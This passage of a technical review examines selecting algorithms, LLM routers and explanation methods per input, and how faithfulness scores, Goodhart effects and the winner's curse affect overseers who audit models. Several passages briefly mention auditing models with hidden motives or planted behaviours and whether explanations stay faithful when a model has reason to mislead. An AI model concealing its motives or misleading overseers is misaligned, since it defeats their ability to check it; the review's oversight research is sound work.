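Selectors won so often that some developers of ordinary SAT programs resented them, and from 2013 the SAT Competition excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two programs. In response, *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) introduced a benchmark library just for selectors. Each scenario in the library is a set of tables recording how every program performed on every input, the features of each input, and how long those features took to compute. Researchers can therefore test a selector by looking up how its chosen programs performed, without running any of them.

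*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports on two contests that used ASlib. Each drew eight entries from four research groups. Eight of the eleven scenarios in 2017 measured running time. On these, the virtual best (a perfect choice of program for every input) was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best program. That average appears to be a geometric mean, and the speedups for individual scenarios range from 11 to 265 times.

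The 2015 winner closed 66% of the gap between the single best program and perfect choice (the virtual best), and the 2017 winner closed 62%. Both figures use average running time, counting each run that hit the time limit as ten times the limit. Closing 62% of the gap can be only a modest speedup. For example, if perfect choice takes 1 minute on average and the single best program takes 31.8, a selector that closes 62% of the gap takes 12.7 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast as the single best program.

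No entry did well on every scenario. The 2015 winner had an average rank of 1.4 on SAT scenarios but 6.5 out of 8 on the others. In 2017, the two lowest-ranked entries did much worse on average than always using the single best program. The 2017 winner was lucky on one scenario with only 100 inputs, where it closed nearly the whole gap. When Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than 1% of the runs did as well, and a median run would have put it third overall.

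The other three scenarios in 2017 scored the quality of a result instead of running time, which makes them more like choosing an explanation. Perfect choice offered much less gain in these scenarios, beating the single best program by factors of only 1.7, 1.04 and 1.02. The scenario with the smallest factor involved choosing among 30 machine-learning algorithms for each of only 105 datasets. Six of the eight entries closed at most 5% of the gap between the single best algorithm and perfect choice. Lindauer and colleagues then tried a simple selector on 100 random splits of the same data, and it did worse than the single best algorithm on 18 of them.

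In the scenario with a factor of 1.04, which had 9,720 inputs, the best entry closed 85% of the gap. The two problems differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the theory that a selector needs many scored inputs when the differences between methods are small. Faithfulness scores usually lie on a bounded scale, so an overseer's gains should be closer to those on the quality scenarios than to a factor of 31.8.

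### Black-box optimisation and new problem classes

In black-box optimisation, a program searches for the lowest value of a function that it can only sample point by point. Kostovska, Džeroski and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems*, tested selectors on 24 such functions, each in ten versions. The selectors used features calculated from sampled points, and every selector beat every fixed program by a large margin. The type of machine learning they used made little difference.

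This result is weaker than it looks. Kostovska and colleagues did not count the samples used to compute the features, although there were 100,000 per problem, ten times as many as any of the programs could use. Their training data also seems to have included versions of all 24 functions, so a selector could do well just by recognising which function it had been given.

Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, measured how much such recognition can help. The experiment used the same 24 functions and five optimisation programs. The error was the share of program pairs that a selector ranked in the wrong order. A baseline that gave the programs' average ranking for every input had an error of about 0.3.

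When the training data contained versions of every function, standard features reduced the error to 0.10, and features designed to be useless for selection reduced it to 0.13. The best selector, with an error of 0.05, used only a label identifying the function. When Petelin held out whole functions, all of these selectors did about as well as the average ranking. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) also describes poor generalisation in selectors built on the standard features.

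*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) presents a test that exposes shortcuts of this kind. Some optimisation programs use only the order of the sampled values, so stretching the scale unevenly while keeping that order doesn't change what they do. It shouldn't change a prediction of which program will perform best either. But when Tanaka and colleagues stretched their test problems, the predictor's R² (the share of the variation it explained) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A predictor limited to features that stretching can't change had an R² of 0.45 before and after stretching.

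On ordinary test data, the more reliable predictor therefore looked much worse. An overseer could run a similar test on a selector of explanation methods by changing prompt details that shouldn't affect which method works best and checking whether the selector's choice changes.

### Language-model routers

Routers take the same kind of input as an overseer's selector but choose among models instead of explanation methods. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routers using 21 datasets and 33 models. One test used 20 small open models, and the other used 13 leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained the routers on 70% of the queries and tested them on the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

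| Models | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each dataset | Virtual best | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small | 68.01 | 71.94 | 73.10 | 91.64 | 17% |
| 13 leading | 65.96 | 68.58 | 69.16 | 85.66 | 13% |

Several routers did worse than the best single model. Choosing among the small models, the router RouterDC scored 61.33%, almost seven points below always using Qwen3-8B. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 49.67% on nine of the ten datasets in the second test, where GPT-5 averaged about 65.6%, even though the router could choose GPT-5.

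The percentages for the gap closed are rough and probably understate what the routers achieved, because Li and colleagues count the virtual best as correct if any model answered correctly, even by a lucky guess. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the virtual best among the small models scored 97%, although none of them reached 60% alone. If twenty models guessed at random, at least one would be correct 99.7% of the time. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) suggests collecting several responses from each model to each query, which would show how many of these successes are repeatable.

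Most of the routers' gain seems to come from recognising the type of task. The best router in both tests was a version of Avengers, which groups similar training queries into 64 clusters and uses whichever model did best in each cluster. A router with about 14 billion trained parameters did no better. With the leading models, Avengers beat GPT-5 by 18.5 points on a software-engineering dataset, 9.1 on a factual dataset and 6.0 on a dataset of open-ended requests. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on the other seven datasets.

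Avengers was much weaker at distinguishing individual queries. When at most three of the 20 small models had answered a query correctly, it picked one of those models only 24.6% of the time. This suggests that an overseer could get most of the benefit of a learned selector from a lookup table that matches each type of question to an explanation method.

A larger pool of models may not help much. *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 8,500 models and found that a capable router improves as the number of candidates grows, but that most existing routers have much room for improvement. Li and colleagues found that adding models to a pool of moderate size gains little, even if the router always picks the best model for each input.

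### Routers on unseen domains

*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tested a new router on Li and colleagues' 20 small models. For each query, a separate decision model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to 16 questions, such as whether the task requires code and how many reasoning steps it needs. The router uses these probabilities to predict how well each small model would do, and picks the one with the highest prediction.

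The router scored 72.64% on new queries from familiar datasets, against 69.23% for always using Qwen3-8B. Its score fell to 67.02% when Perifanis and colleagues held out one dataset at a time, and to 65.66% when they held out a whole domain, such as mathematics or code.

Li and colleagues' published results allow a comparison of these two lower scores with Qwen3-8B, which Perifanis and colleagues don't make. Qwen3-8B has the best average among the 20 models whichever dataset or domain is left out. Someone using the same training data to choose a single model would therefore have chosen Qwen3-8B every time and scored 69.23%. The router scored 2.2 points lower on unseen datasets and 3.6 points lower on unseen domains.

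Perifanis and colleagues also had the router abstain when the answers to its 16 questions were too uncertain. With a threshold set on familiar data, this raised accuracy on unseen domains only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The answers describe the query, and their uncertainty can be low even when the router has no data on how the 20 models perform on similar queries.

In another experiment, they replaced the 16 answers with a label for the query's broad domain. Averaged over five splits of the familiar data, this version scored 71.08%, compared with 72.08% for the full router and 68.81% for the best single model. The domain label alone therefore achieved about 70% of the full router's gain over the best single model. They also gave the decision model a summary of each candidate's past results and asked it to pick one directly. This scored 68.78%, slightly below always using Qwen3-8B. An overseer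 who asks a model to choose an explanation tool might therefore do no better than one who always uses the same tool.

Other routers also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of query. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* found that no router it compared beat the best single model on such queries when only quality counted. Milder shifts in the kind of query do less damage. In *LLM Router* (2026), six routers trained only on science and engineering questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower on humanities and social science than the same routers trained on a full mix of queries. The router that did best when trained on the full mix lost the most and dropped to fourth place.

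The single best method is therefore the safer default on unfamiliar inputs. Moving from models with known hidden behaviours to ordinary models is probably one of the larger shifts in inputs.

### Exact measurement

The selectors in this section learned from better labels than an overseer usually has. After a SAT program stops, anyone can see how long it took and whether it solved the formula. This makes ASlib's tables possible and faulty selectors easy to spot. One entry in the 2017 competition closed only 7% of the gap, and a fixed version closed 43%.

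Measurement is less exact for language-model routers than for algorithm portfolios. A computer can check most answers in mathematics and code, but for three of the ten datasets in the test of leading models, Li and colleagues had another language model grade the responses. On one of these, the ArenaHard dataset of open-ended requests, a router called GraphRouter scored 86.31%, while the best single model scored 77.17%. GraphRouter may have been good at matching requests to models, or it may have learned the kinds of responses the grader scored highly. Without ArenaHard, its lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2.

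Choosing an explanation method is even harder, because an unfaithful explanation may leave no record of the failure. When SATzilla chooses badly, the solver it picked runs slowly or times out, and its developers can add that failure to the training data. A selector of explanation methods trained on a proxy score learns to choose whichever methods score well, and testing it on new inputs with the same score can't show whether those methods are faithful.

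## Faithfulness scores as training labels

Researchers have never agreed on one way to score faithfulness, so what a selector learns depends on which score its developers choose. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduced ways to score explanations without human raters. They sorted the scores into 41 groups, 18 of which aim directly at faithfulness. Many newer tools for language models produce explanations in ordinary language, but only two of the 41 groups have a published record of use on such explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think researchers could adapt another 15. They didn't test the scores against each other, and they note that few come with any threshold for a good explanation.

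### Removing parts of the input

One large family of scores checks what happens to the model's output when the features that an explanation calls important disappear. Let s(x) be the model's support for the output being explained, such as the probability it gave its answer on input x. An attribution method ranks the d features of x. The insertion curve starts from a blank input, restores the features from most to least important, and records s after each step. The score is the area under this curve:

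insertion area = (1/d) × Σ s(x with only its top i features), summed over i = 1 to d.

A large area under the insertion curve means that a few features were enough to bring the answer back. Deletion usually starts from the full input and removes the most important features first, so a small area under its curve is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

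Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only a set R of important features, such as highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the answer depended on R, and a low sufficiency score is good because it means R alone preserves the answer. The two scores can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Never boring, great acting" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing "never" lowers the probability to 0.4, while removing "great" lowers it only to 0.7, so "never" has the better comprehensiveness score (0.5 versus 0.2). But the probability is 0.9 with "great" alone and 0.5 with "never" alone, so "great" has the better sufficiency score (0 versus 0.4).

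Redundancy is a particular problem for comprehensiveness. If either of two phrases in a prompt would make the model refuse, deleting one doesn't stop the refusal, so a correct explanation that cites only that phrase scores zero. The same explanation gets the maximum score on sufficiency, which is a good reason to compute both metrics.

The standard objection to all these scores is that they test the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training. The output may fall because a text with half its words missing is strange, not because those words mattered. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak, since removing the words did change this particular model's output. They argue instead that the model never learned how to treat such inputs, so its response depends partly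 on arbitrary factors such as its random initialisation. For example, suppose a model learned to judge the sentiment of single words. If a test replaces the word with a blank symbol that never appeared in training, every importance score depends on the model's arbitrary response to that symbol.

One response is to train the model on such inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training input with most of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. ROAR, an earlier test, removes the supposedly important features and then retrains the model. But retraining produces a different model from the one the overseer wanted to explain, and someone auditing a finished language model usually can't retrain it.

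Another solution is to fill the gaps with realistic content, without changing the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes versions that use a generative network or values from real data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) adds a complication from ROAD, a test of this type, which is that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the answer. Filling the gaps is probably the better option for an overseer, since a language model can fluently rewrite a prompt without the phrase being tested.

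### Infidelity

Infidelity treats an attribution as a set of numerical predictions. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a random change subtracted from the input. The attribution predicts that the output will drop by φ·I, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

If the attribution predicts a drop of 0.3 and the output drops by 0.1, that change contributes an error of 0.04. Lower is better.

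Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, shuffled the numbers in an explanation so that the sizes stayed right but belonged to the wrong feature values. The shuffled version usually got a better infidelity score than the original. They conclude that infidelity largely tests whether attributions have the right size. However, they used only one kind of random change, small Gaussian noise, at a default setting. An overseer could choose changes that match the question, such as deleting whole sentences, but would then have to repeat the shuffling test to see whether shuffled explanations still scored better.

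### Agreement with a reference explanation

Explanations that take a lot of computation can be used to score ones that take little. When there are few features, a computer can calculate exact Shapley values φ* and then score a quick estimate φ by −Σ(φⱼ − φ*ⱼ)². This score measures resemblance to the reference, so a gradient method scores worse for estimating a different quantity, and a method that shares the reference's mistakes scores better. If the comparison includes only methods that estimate the same quantity, any difference from the reference is approximation error, which is a well-defined target for a selector.

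The reference can also come from people who mark the parts of an input they consider important. Scoring explanations against known or annotated answers is the largest of Dembinsky and colleagues' groups, with 119 publications. They warn that human annotations tend to measure plausibility. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and no annotator marked the postcode, a faithful explanation gets a low score. An overseer most needs to find cases like this. Researchers can avoid the problem by using data or models for which they know the true cause, but then the labels come from artificial cases.

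### Counterfactual simulatability

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. It can score explanations written as paragraphs as well as lists of features, so it suits language models better than the other scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output on the original input. Forward simulation is easier to pass because an explanation can reveal that output.

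Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 language models. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and an edited question, and predicts the first model's answer to the edited question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, then

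normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has a normalised gain of 30%. The division corrects for how little an already accurate predictor can improve, a limit that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also notes. However, dividing also magnifies noise when A₀ is close to 1.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's description. The second question in each pair came from another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs that deletion produces. Averaged over five predictors, the models' explanations of their own answers had normalised gains of 11% to 37%. No model could score 100%, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Qwen3-32B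 scored 36%, and its highest possible score was 78%.

An explanation might help a predictor without being faithful. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the swapped-in explanations still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. An explainer without that knowledge can therefore get most of the score by guessing why a model would give that answer, and a selector trained on the score could learn to prefer good guesses.

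The result also depends on the predictor. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a large counterfactual test, explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones. Averaging over several predictors, as Mayne and colleagues did, makes the score depend less on any one of them but hides opposite effects like these. An overseer should use the predictor that will read the explanations.

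An average score can also obscure bad individual explanations. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the edited question wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men. A per-input selector would be most valuable if it could spot such cases and choose another method, but it would need a score for each individual explanation, and producing that score takes many edited questions per input.

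### How far the scores agree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tests a faithfulness score by its diagnosticity, the probability that the score ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Selbæk and Hammer estimated a similar probability on 13 tabular datasets by damaging explanations, so that they knew which of each pair was better. The table shows how often six scores ranked the intact explanation higher, where chance is 50%.

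| Score | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's own | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and tests whether the output drops more for sets with higher total attribution. Selbæk and Hammer's score rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation and measures how accurate the rebuilt predictions are on new data. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated an attribution is on a few features, and a selector trained on either would learn to prefer damaged explanations.

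This test was fairly easy, since even max-sensitivity, which measures only stability, passed it. The scores agree much less when comparing two intact explanations from different methods, which is the comparison a selector has to make. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked four methods on the same dataset and model, the rank correlation of their own score averaged 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, 0.43 with infidelity, and close to zero with max-sensitivity, sparseness and complexity. They computed the established scores on 200 inputs at a time, so labels for single inputs would be noisier.

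*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 17 scores to 13 methods on models that read documents. Several faithfulness scores agreed moderately or strongly, but infidelity and a score called monotonicity were unreliable. Occlusion, which blanks out one part of the input at a time, was the most faithful method overall, so it may be hard to improve on always using occlusion in that setting. However, occlusion works much like the deletion scores used to evaluate it. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that scores with similar mechanisms rank methods alike, while scores designed to fix their flaws rank methods notably differently. Agreement among several deletion scores is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

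Small settings also affect faithfulness scores. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), the correlation between monotonicity and a deletion score was −0.67 when white pixels replaced the removed ones and −0.01 with a uniform replacement. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods which did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. Møller and colleagues, however, found that changing the replacement moved their scores but left the order of three methods the same.

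Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this conflict isn't measurement error. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations in opposite orders, and trace the differences to what the explanation claims, which altered inputs test the claim, and how the results are combined into one number. The concept of faithfulness doesn't determine these choices, so they have to be based on the intended use. Their example is American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The rules support some ways of scoring those reasons but leave other choices unresolved.

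Which faithfulness score an overseer needs depends on the question. Comprehensiveness is the right score for showing that an agent wouldn't have deleted a file without a certain instruction, while sufficiency is closer if the concern is that the instruction would trigger a deletion in any context. A selector trained on an average of the two scores would learn to choose methods that are poorly suited to either question.

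### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that developers can greatly raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. The researchers also inflated another set of scores designed to prevent such exploits. A high score is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

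Training on a faithfulness score can make the score harder to interpret even when nobody is trying to game it. Møller and colleagues trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce attributions that maximise the insertion area. Across four image models it averaged 0.49 on the combined insertion and deletion score, higher than any of the eight other methods, although it came fifth on one of the models. It also had the best stability, and smaller deletions guided by its attributions were enough to change the model's prediction. These results are encouraging, but the main test used the same kinds of masking as the training, so some of Ra-NEM's lead may come from having been trained on a similar task.

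### When a learned selector is worth having

How much a selector can add depends on whether anyone can score a new explanation and on what scoring it requires.

Some faithfulness scores take little compute. Sufficiency takes one extra run of the model per explanation, so an overseer who has already run five methods can score all five with five more runs and keep the best, without training a selector. The overseer can also search directly for a high-scoring explanation instead of choosing among methods, as Hase and colleagues did with a method that beat the next best by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. A selector could still save time if the explanation methods themselves are slow. In Møller and colleagues' tests, one method that masks random parts of an image took 12.8 seconds per explanation, while Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds.

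A selector can save money when the score is expensive. Scoring one explanation by simulatability with ten edited prompts and five predictors takes 50 predictions, so scoring five methods takes 250, plus ten runs of the audited model to see what it actually does. A selector replaces all of this with one quick prediction. However, each training input needs the same scoring, so a selector trained on 4,000 inputs saves work overall only after about 4,000 new ones. It will also choose less accurately than direct scoring would, so the overseer should compare it with scoring only the two most promising methods, which takes less work than scoring all five.

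Many of the most important questions in oversight have no faithfulness score. In the PyPI incident, for example, nobody could look up whether the model believed its surroundings were simulated. Labels for such questions have to come from other cases, such as models with a planted behaviour, and the selector is useful only if its choices transfer from those cases. The routers' results on unfamiliar kinds of query suggest they may not. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether explanations that are faithful in harmless settings stay faithful when a model has a reason to mislead.

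This last situation is easy to mistake for the first. An overseer who wants to know about a hidden motive can always compute a sufficiency score for every method instead, but those scores measure something else.

### Selecting on noise

Noise inflates the virtual best even when the score measures the right thing, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose several methods are equally faithful on an input, and each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With three methods, the highest score exceeds the true value by 0.85σ on average, because the expected maximum of three independent standard normal variables is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. With ten methods, the average excess is 1.54σ.

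Scoring more inputs doesn't reduce the excess. Noise cancels out in the single best method's average, but the virtual best uses the highest score on each input, so noise keeps biasing its average upward. With three methods, the apparent gap between the two averages settles at 0.85σ, even though no real gap exists.

The effect can be as large as the gains a selector is meant to deliver. If a predictor is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on ten edited prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Three equally good methods, each scored on its own ten prompts, would show a gap of about 0.10, the same as in the earlier example of recalled and worked-out answers. Scoring every method on the same ten prompts helps, because noise that shifts all the scores equally doesn't change their ranking.

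The inflation is worse when each label is a single right or wrong prediction. Suppose three predictors each use a different explanation, each predictor is right 60% of the time independently of the others, and nothing about the input indicates which will be right. The virtual best counts as right whenever at least one predictor is right, so its accuracy appears to be 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

| Methods | Winner's score too high by | Apparent virtual best of 60% predictors |
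|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 84.0% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 93.6% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 99.0% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 99.99% |

No selector could do better than 60% here. A researcher who took the 93.6% at face value would conclude that selection was very promising and that every selector so far had fallen short.

Held-out rescoring corrects the error. The researcher scores every method twice on each input, using separate edited prompts, then picks the method that scores best in the first set and reports its score from the second. Any luck that helped the method win the first set doesn't affect its second score. In the example, a predictor that was right on one edited prompt is right on the next 60% of the time, so the corrected virtual best is 60% and the gap disappears. With normal noise, the chosen method's second score equals its true value on average.

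When the methods really differ, noise will sometimes make the researcher pick the wrong one, so the rescored figure tends to be slightly below the true virtual best. The uncorrected figure tends to be above it. Reporting both figures gives a range for the gap that a selector could close, and using more prompts per input narrows the range.

Noise is another reason to train a selector on the scores themselves instead of the name of the winning method. When three methods are equally good, noise determines which one wins, and a flexible selector may memorise these random winners. A selector trained on the scores can average over similar inputs and learn that the methods are about equal.

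Rescoring removes only the chance error that differs between the two sets of prompts. If a predictor model consistently misreads one style of explanation, both scores will contain the same error. An overseer can catch some of these errors by choosing methods with one kind of score, such as sufficiency, and checking the choices with another that works differently, such as counterfactual simulatability.

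## Experiments that select, reject or combine explanations for each input

Researchers have run only a handful of experiments that use a rule to choose, for each input, which explanation to give, whether to give one at all, or how to combine several. They used small models, the largest of which were text classifiers from the generation of BERT, a language model released in 2018. In the most careful of these experiments, choosing per input saved computation and improved many of the worst explanations. There is much less evidence that it makes explanations more faithful than using one good method for every input.

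### A cheap explainer and a costlier one

Shapley values are a natural place to test selection, because the target is well defined and anyone with enough computing power can get close to it. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [h(S ∪ {i}) − h(S)] ÷ C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here d is the number of features, h(S) is the model's support for the output when it sees only the features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

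Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is negative from the words "not amazing". The probability is 0.5 with neither word, 0.6 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "amazing" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.1 when "amazing" is absent and by 0.8 when it is present, so the value of "not" is the average, 0.45. Adding "amazing" changes the probability by −0.4 without "not" and by +0.3 with it, so its value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.4, the total rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

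Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ runs of the model. A sampler adds the features one by one in m random orders and averages what each feature contributes, which takes md + 1 runs. A 100-word review with 12 orders takes 1,201 runs. An amortised explainer is a second model that learns from many sampled explanations to predict all the Shapley values of a new input at once. It needs only one run, but some of its explanations are badly wrong.

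Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, built a selector meant to detect those cases. In one example, a classifier labelled a lukewarm review of a pizza as negative. The high-compute reference explanation picked out the words "not amazing", but the low-compute explainer missed them. The researchers tried two ways of estimating how wrong the low-compute explanation is likely to be, so that the selector can decide which inputs need more work.

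Deep uncertainty comes from training the cheap explainer k times with different random seeds (20 times in the experiments). If the copies give very different values on an input x, none of them is reliable there. Leaving out a constant, the measure is the variance among the copies, averaged over features:

s(x) = (1/d) × Σ Var(φᵢ from copy 1, …, φᵢ from copy k), summed over i = 1 to d.

Learned uncertainty needs only one extra network. From the input alone, this network predicts the mean squared difference between the cheap explanation and a sampled one. Training minimises

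Σ (s(x) − difference(x))², summed over the training inputs.

The user then sets α, the share of inputs that should get the cheap explanation. The threshold t is the smallest value for which at least that share of a separate calibration set has s(x) ≤ t. When s(x) is at most t, the selector returns the cheap explanation. When s(x) is higher, the selector runs the sampler too and returns a blend:

λ × cheap explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation.

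Monteiro Paes and colleagues sorted the calibration inputs into bins by s(x) and fitted a separate λ for each bin by least squares, using another sampled explanation as the reference. A blend can be more accurate than either explanation alone because their errors partly cancel. For example, if the fast explanation has a squared error of 0.03, the sampled one has 0.06, and the errors are uncorrelated, the best λ is 2/3 and the blend's squared error is 4/9 × 0.03 + 1/9 × 0.06 = 0.02.

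They tested the method on 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets. The models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult, 12 features), whether a news article gets over 1,400 shares (News, 58 features), whether a Yelp review is positive, and whether a text is toxic (Toxigen). The table gives the low-compute explainer's mean squared error. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

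| Dataset | All inputs | Half judged reliable (at most) | Other half (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the low-compute explainer's error was about eight times as large on the half of inputs judged unreliable as on the other half. On News, it was only about 1.6 times as large. On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty sorted the inputs almost as well as an oracle that knew the true errors. The worst explanations also improved. After the selector blended 20% of the Yelp explanations, the worst 4% had a better rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% of the low-compute explainer's explanations.

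"Error" here means distance from the reference explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state this in the NeurIPS version of their paper and rely on earlier studies for the usefulness of Shapley values. They ran one test on the classifiers directly, deleting the words with the highest attributions and measuring how far accuracy fell. On Yelp, when 60% of reviews had blended explanations, the result was close to that of the reference explanation for the top 30% of words. This test is open to the usual objection that deleting words produces strange inputs.

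More computation did not always give a better explanation. On News and Toxigen, the sampled explanations were further from the reference on average than the low-compute ones, so using only the sampler for the difficult inputs increased the overall error. Blending the two explanations reduced it. Since λ = 1 returns the low-compute explanation, a well-fitted blend should never be much worse than that explanation, and an overseer with unlimited computing power could blend the explanations for every input. The selector gave much of that benefit with fewer runs.

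The training label for learned uncertainty is also flawed because it measures the difference between a low-compute explanation and a noisy sampled one. An input can get a high score merely because the sampler is erratic on that input, and the selector would then send it to that same sampler. Fitting λ limits the damage, but a selector that had to pick one explanation or the other would not have this protection.

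This design requires two methods that estimate the same thing, so it would not work for choosing between a natural-language autoencoder's paragraph and an activation oracle's answer. The closest equivalent for a language model would be one tool used at two levels of effort, such as an oracle that answers a question either once or fifty times. Training that selector would not require knowing which answer was true, only how far the single answer tended to be from the consensus of the fifty. But the selector would then learn to predict the consensus, which may be wrong.

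### Gating by the model's own uncertainty

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses the epistemic uncertainty of the model under study as its signal, whereas the learned selector above estimates how unreliable the explainer is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data near an input. The paper measures it as the variance among predictions from an ensemble, such as the trees in a random forest. For a neural network, the predictions come from running the same network 50 times with some of its units randomly switched off.

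The proposed routing rule compares this uncertainty U(x) with a threshold τ. If U(x) < τ, a cheap explanation method is enough, and otherwise the input goes to a costlier one. Mikriukov and colleagues did not test that rule. They tested a simpler one that gives no explanation when uncertainty is high. Its computing cost, relative to explaining everything, is

q = m/d + (1 − ν),

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty, d is now the number needed for one explanation, and ν is the share of inputs left unexplained. LIME with 5,000 altered inputs and an uncertainty estimate from 50 runs gives m/d = 0.01. Leaving out 30% of the inputs then gives q = 0.01 + 0.70 = 0.71.

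Almost all of the saving comes from explaining fewer inputs. Skipping 30% of inputs at random would save slightly more, so the uncertainty estimate is worth computing only if the skipped explanations would have been worse than the rest.

The study's main evidence for this is a set of correlations. The researchers altered inputs by increasing amounts, for example by adding noise or deleting values. At each level of alteration, they averaged the uncertainty over up to 100 inputs, and also averaged how closely each explanation agreed with the one for the unaltered input. Across levels, the rank correlation between these averages was below −0.6 for most combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. For photographs of tomato leaves, it was −1.0.

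These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each uses at most seven points. Any two quantities will have a rank correlation of −1 if one steadily rises and the other steadily falls as noise increases. An overseer also needs to know which inputs have unstable explanations at a given noise level, and an average over inputs can't show that.

In a second experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the inputs of three datasets into low, medium and high uncertainty, took 50 from each group, and explained a random forest's predictions with SHAP, a family of tools for computing Shapley values. At every noise level and on every dataset, explanations were most stable for low-uncertainty inputs, a little less stable for medium and much less stable for high.

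They also tested deferral on 5,000 altered inputs per dataset. They counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking had a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings) of at least 0.7 with the original ranking. The middle column below is calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Dataset | Stable, all inputs | Stable, after leaving out the most uncertain half |
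|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

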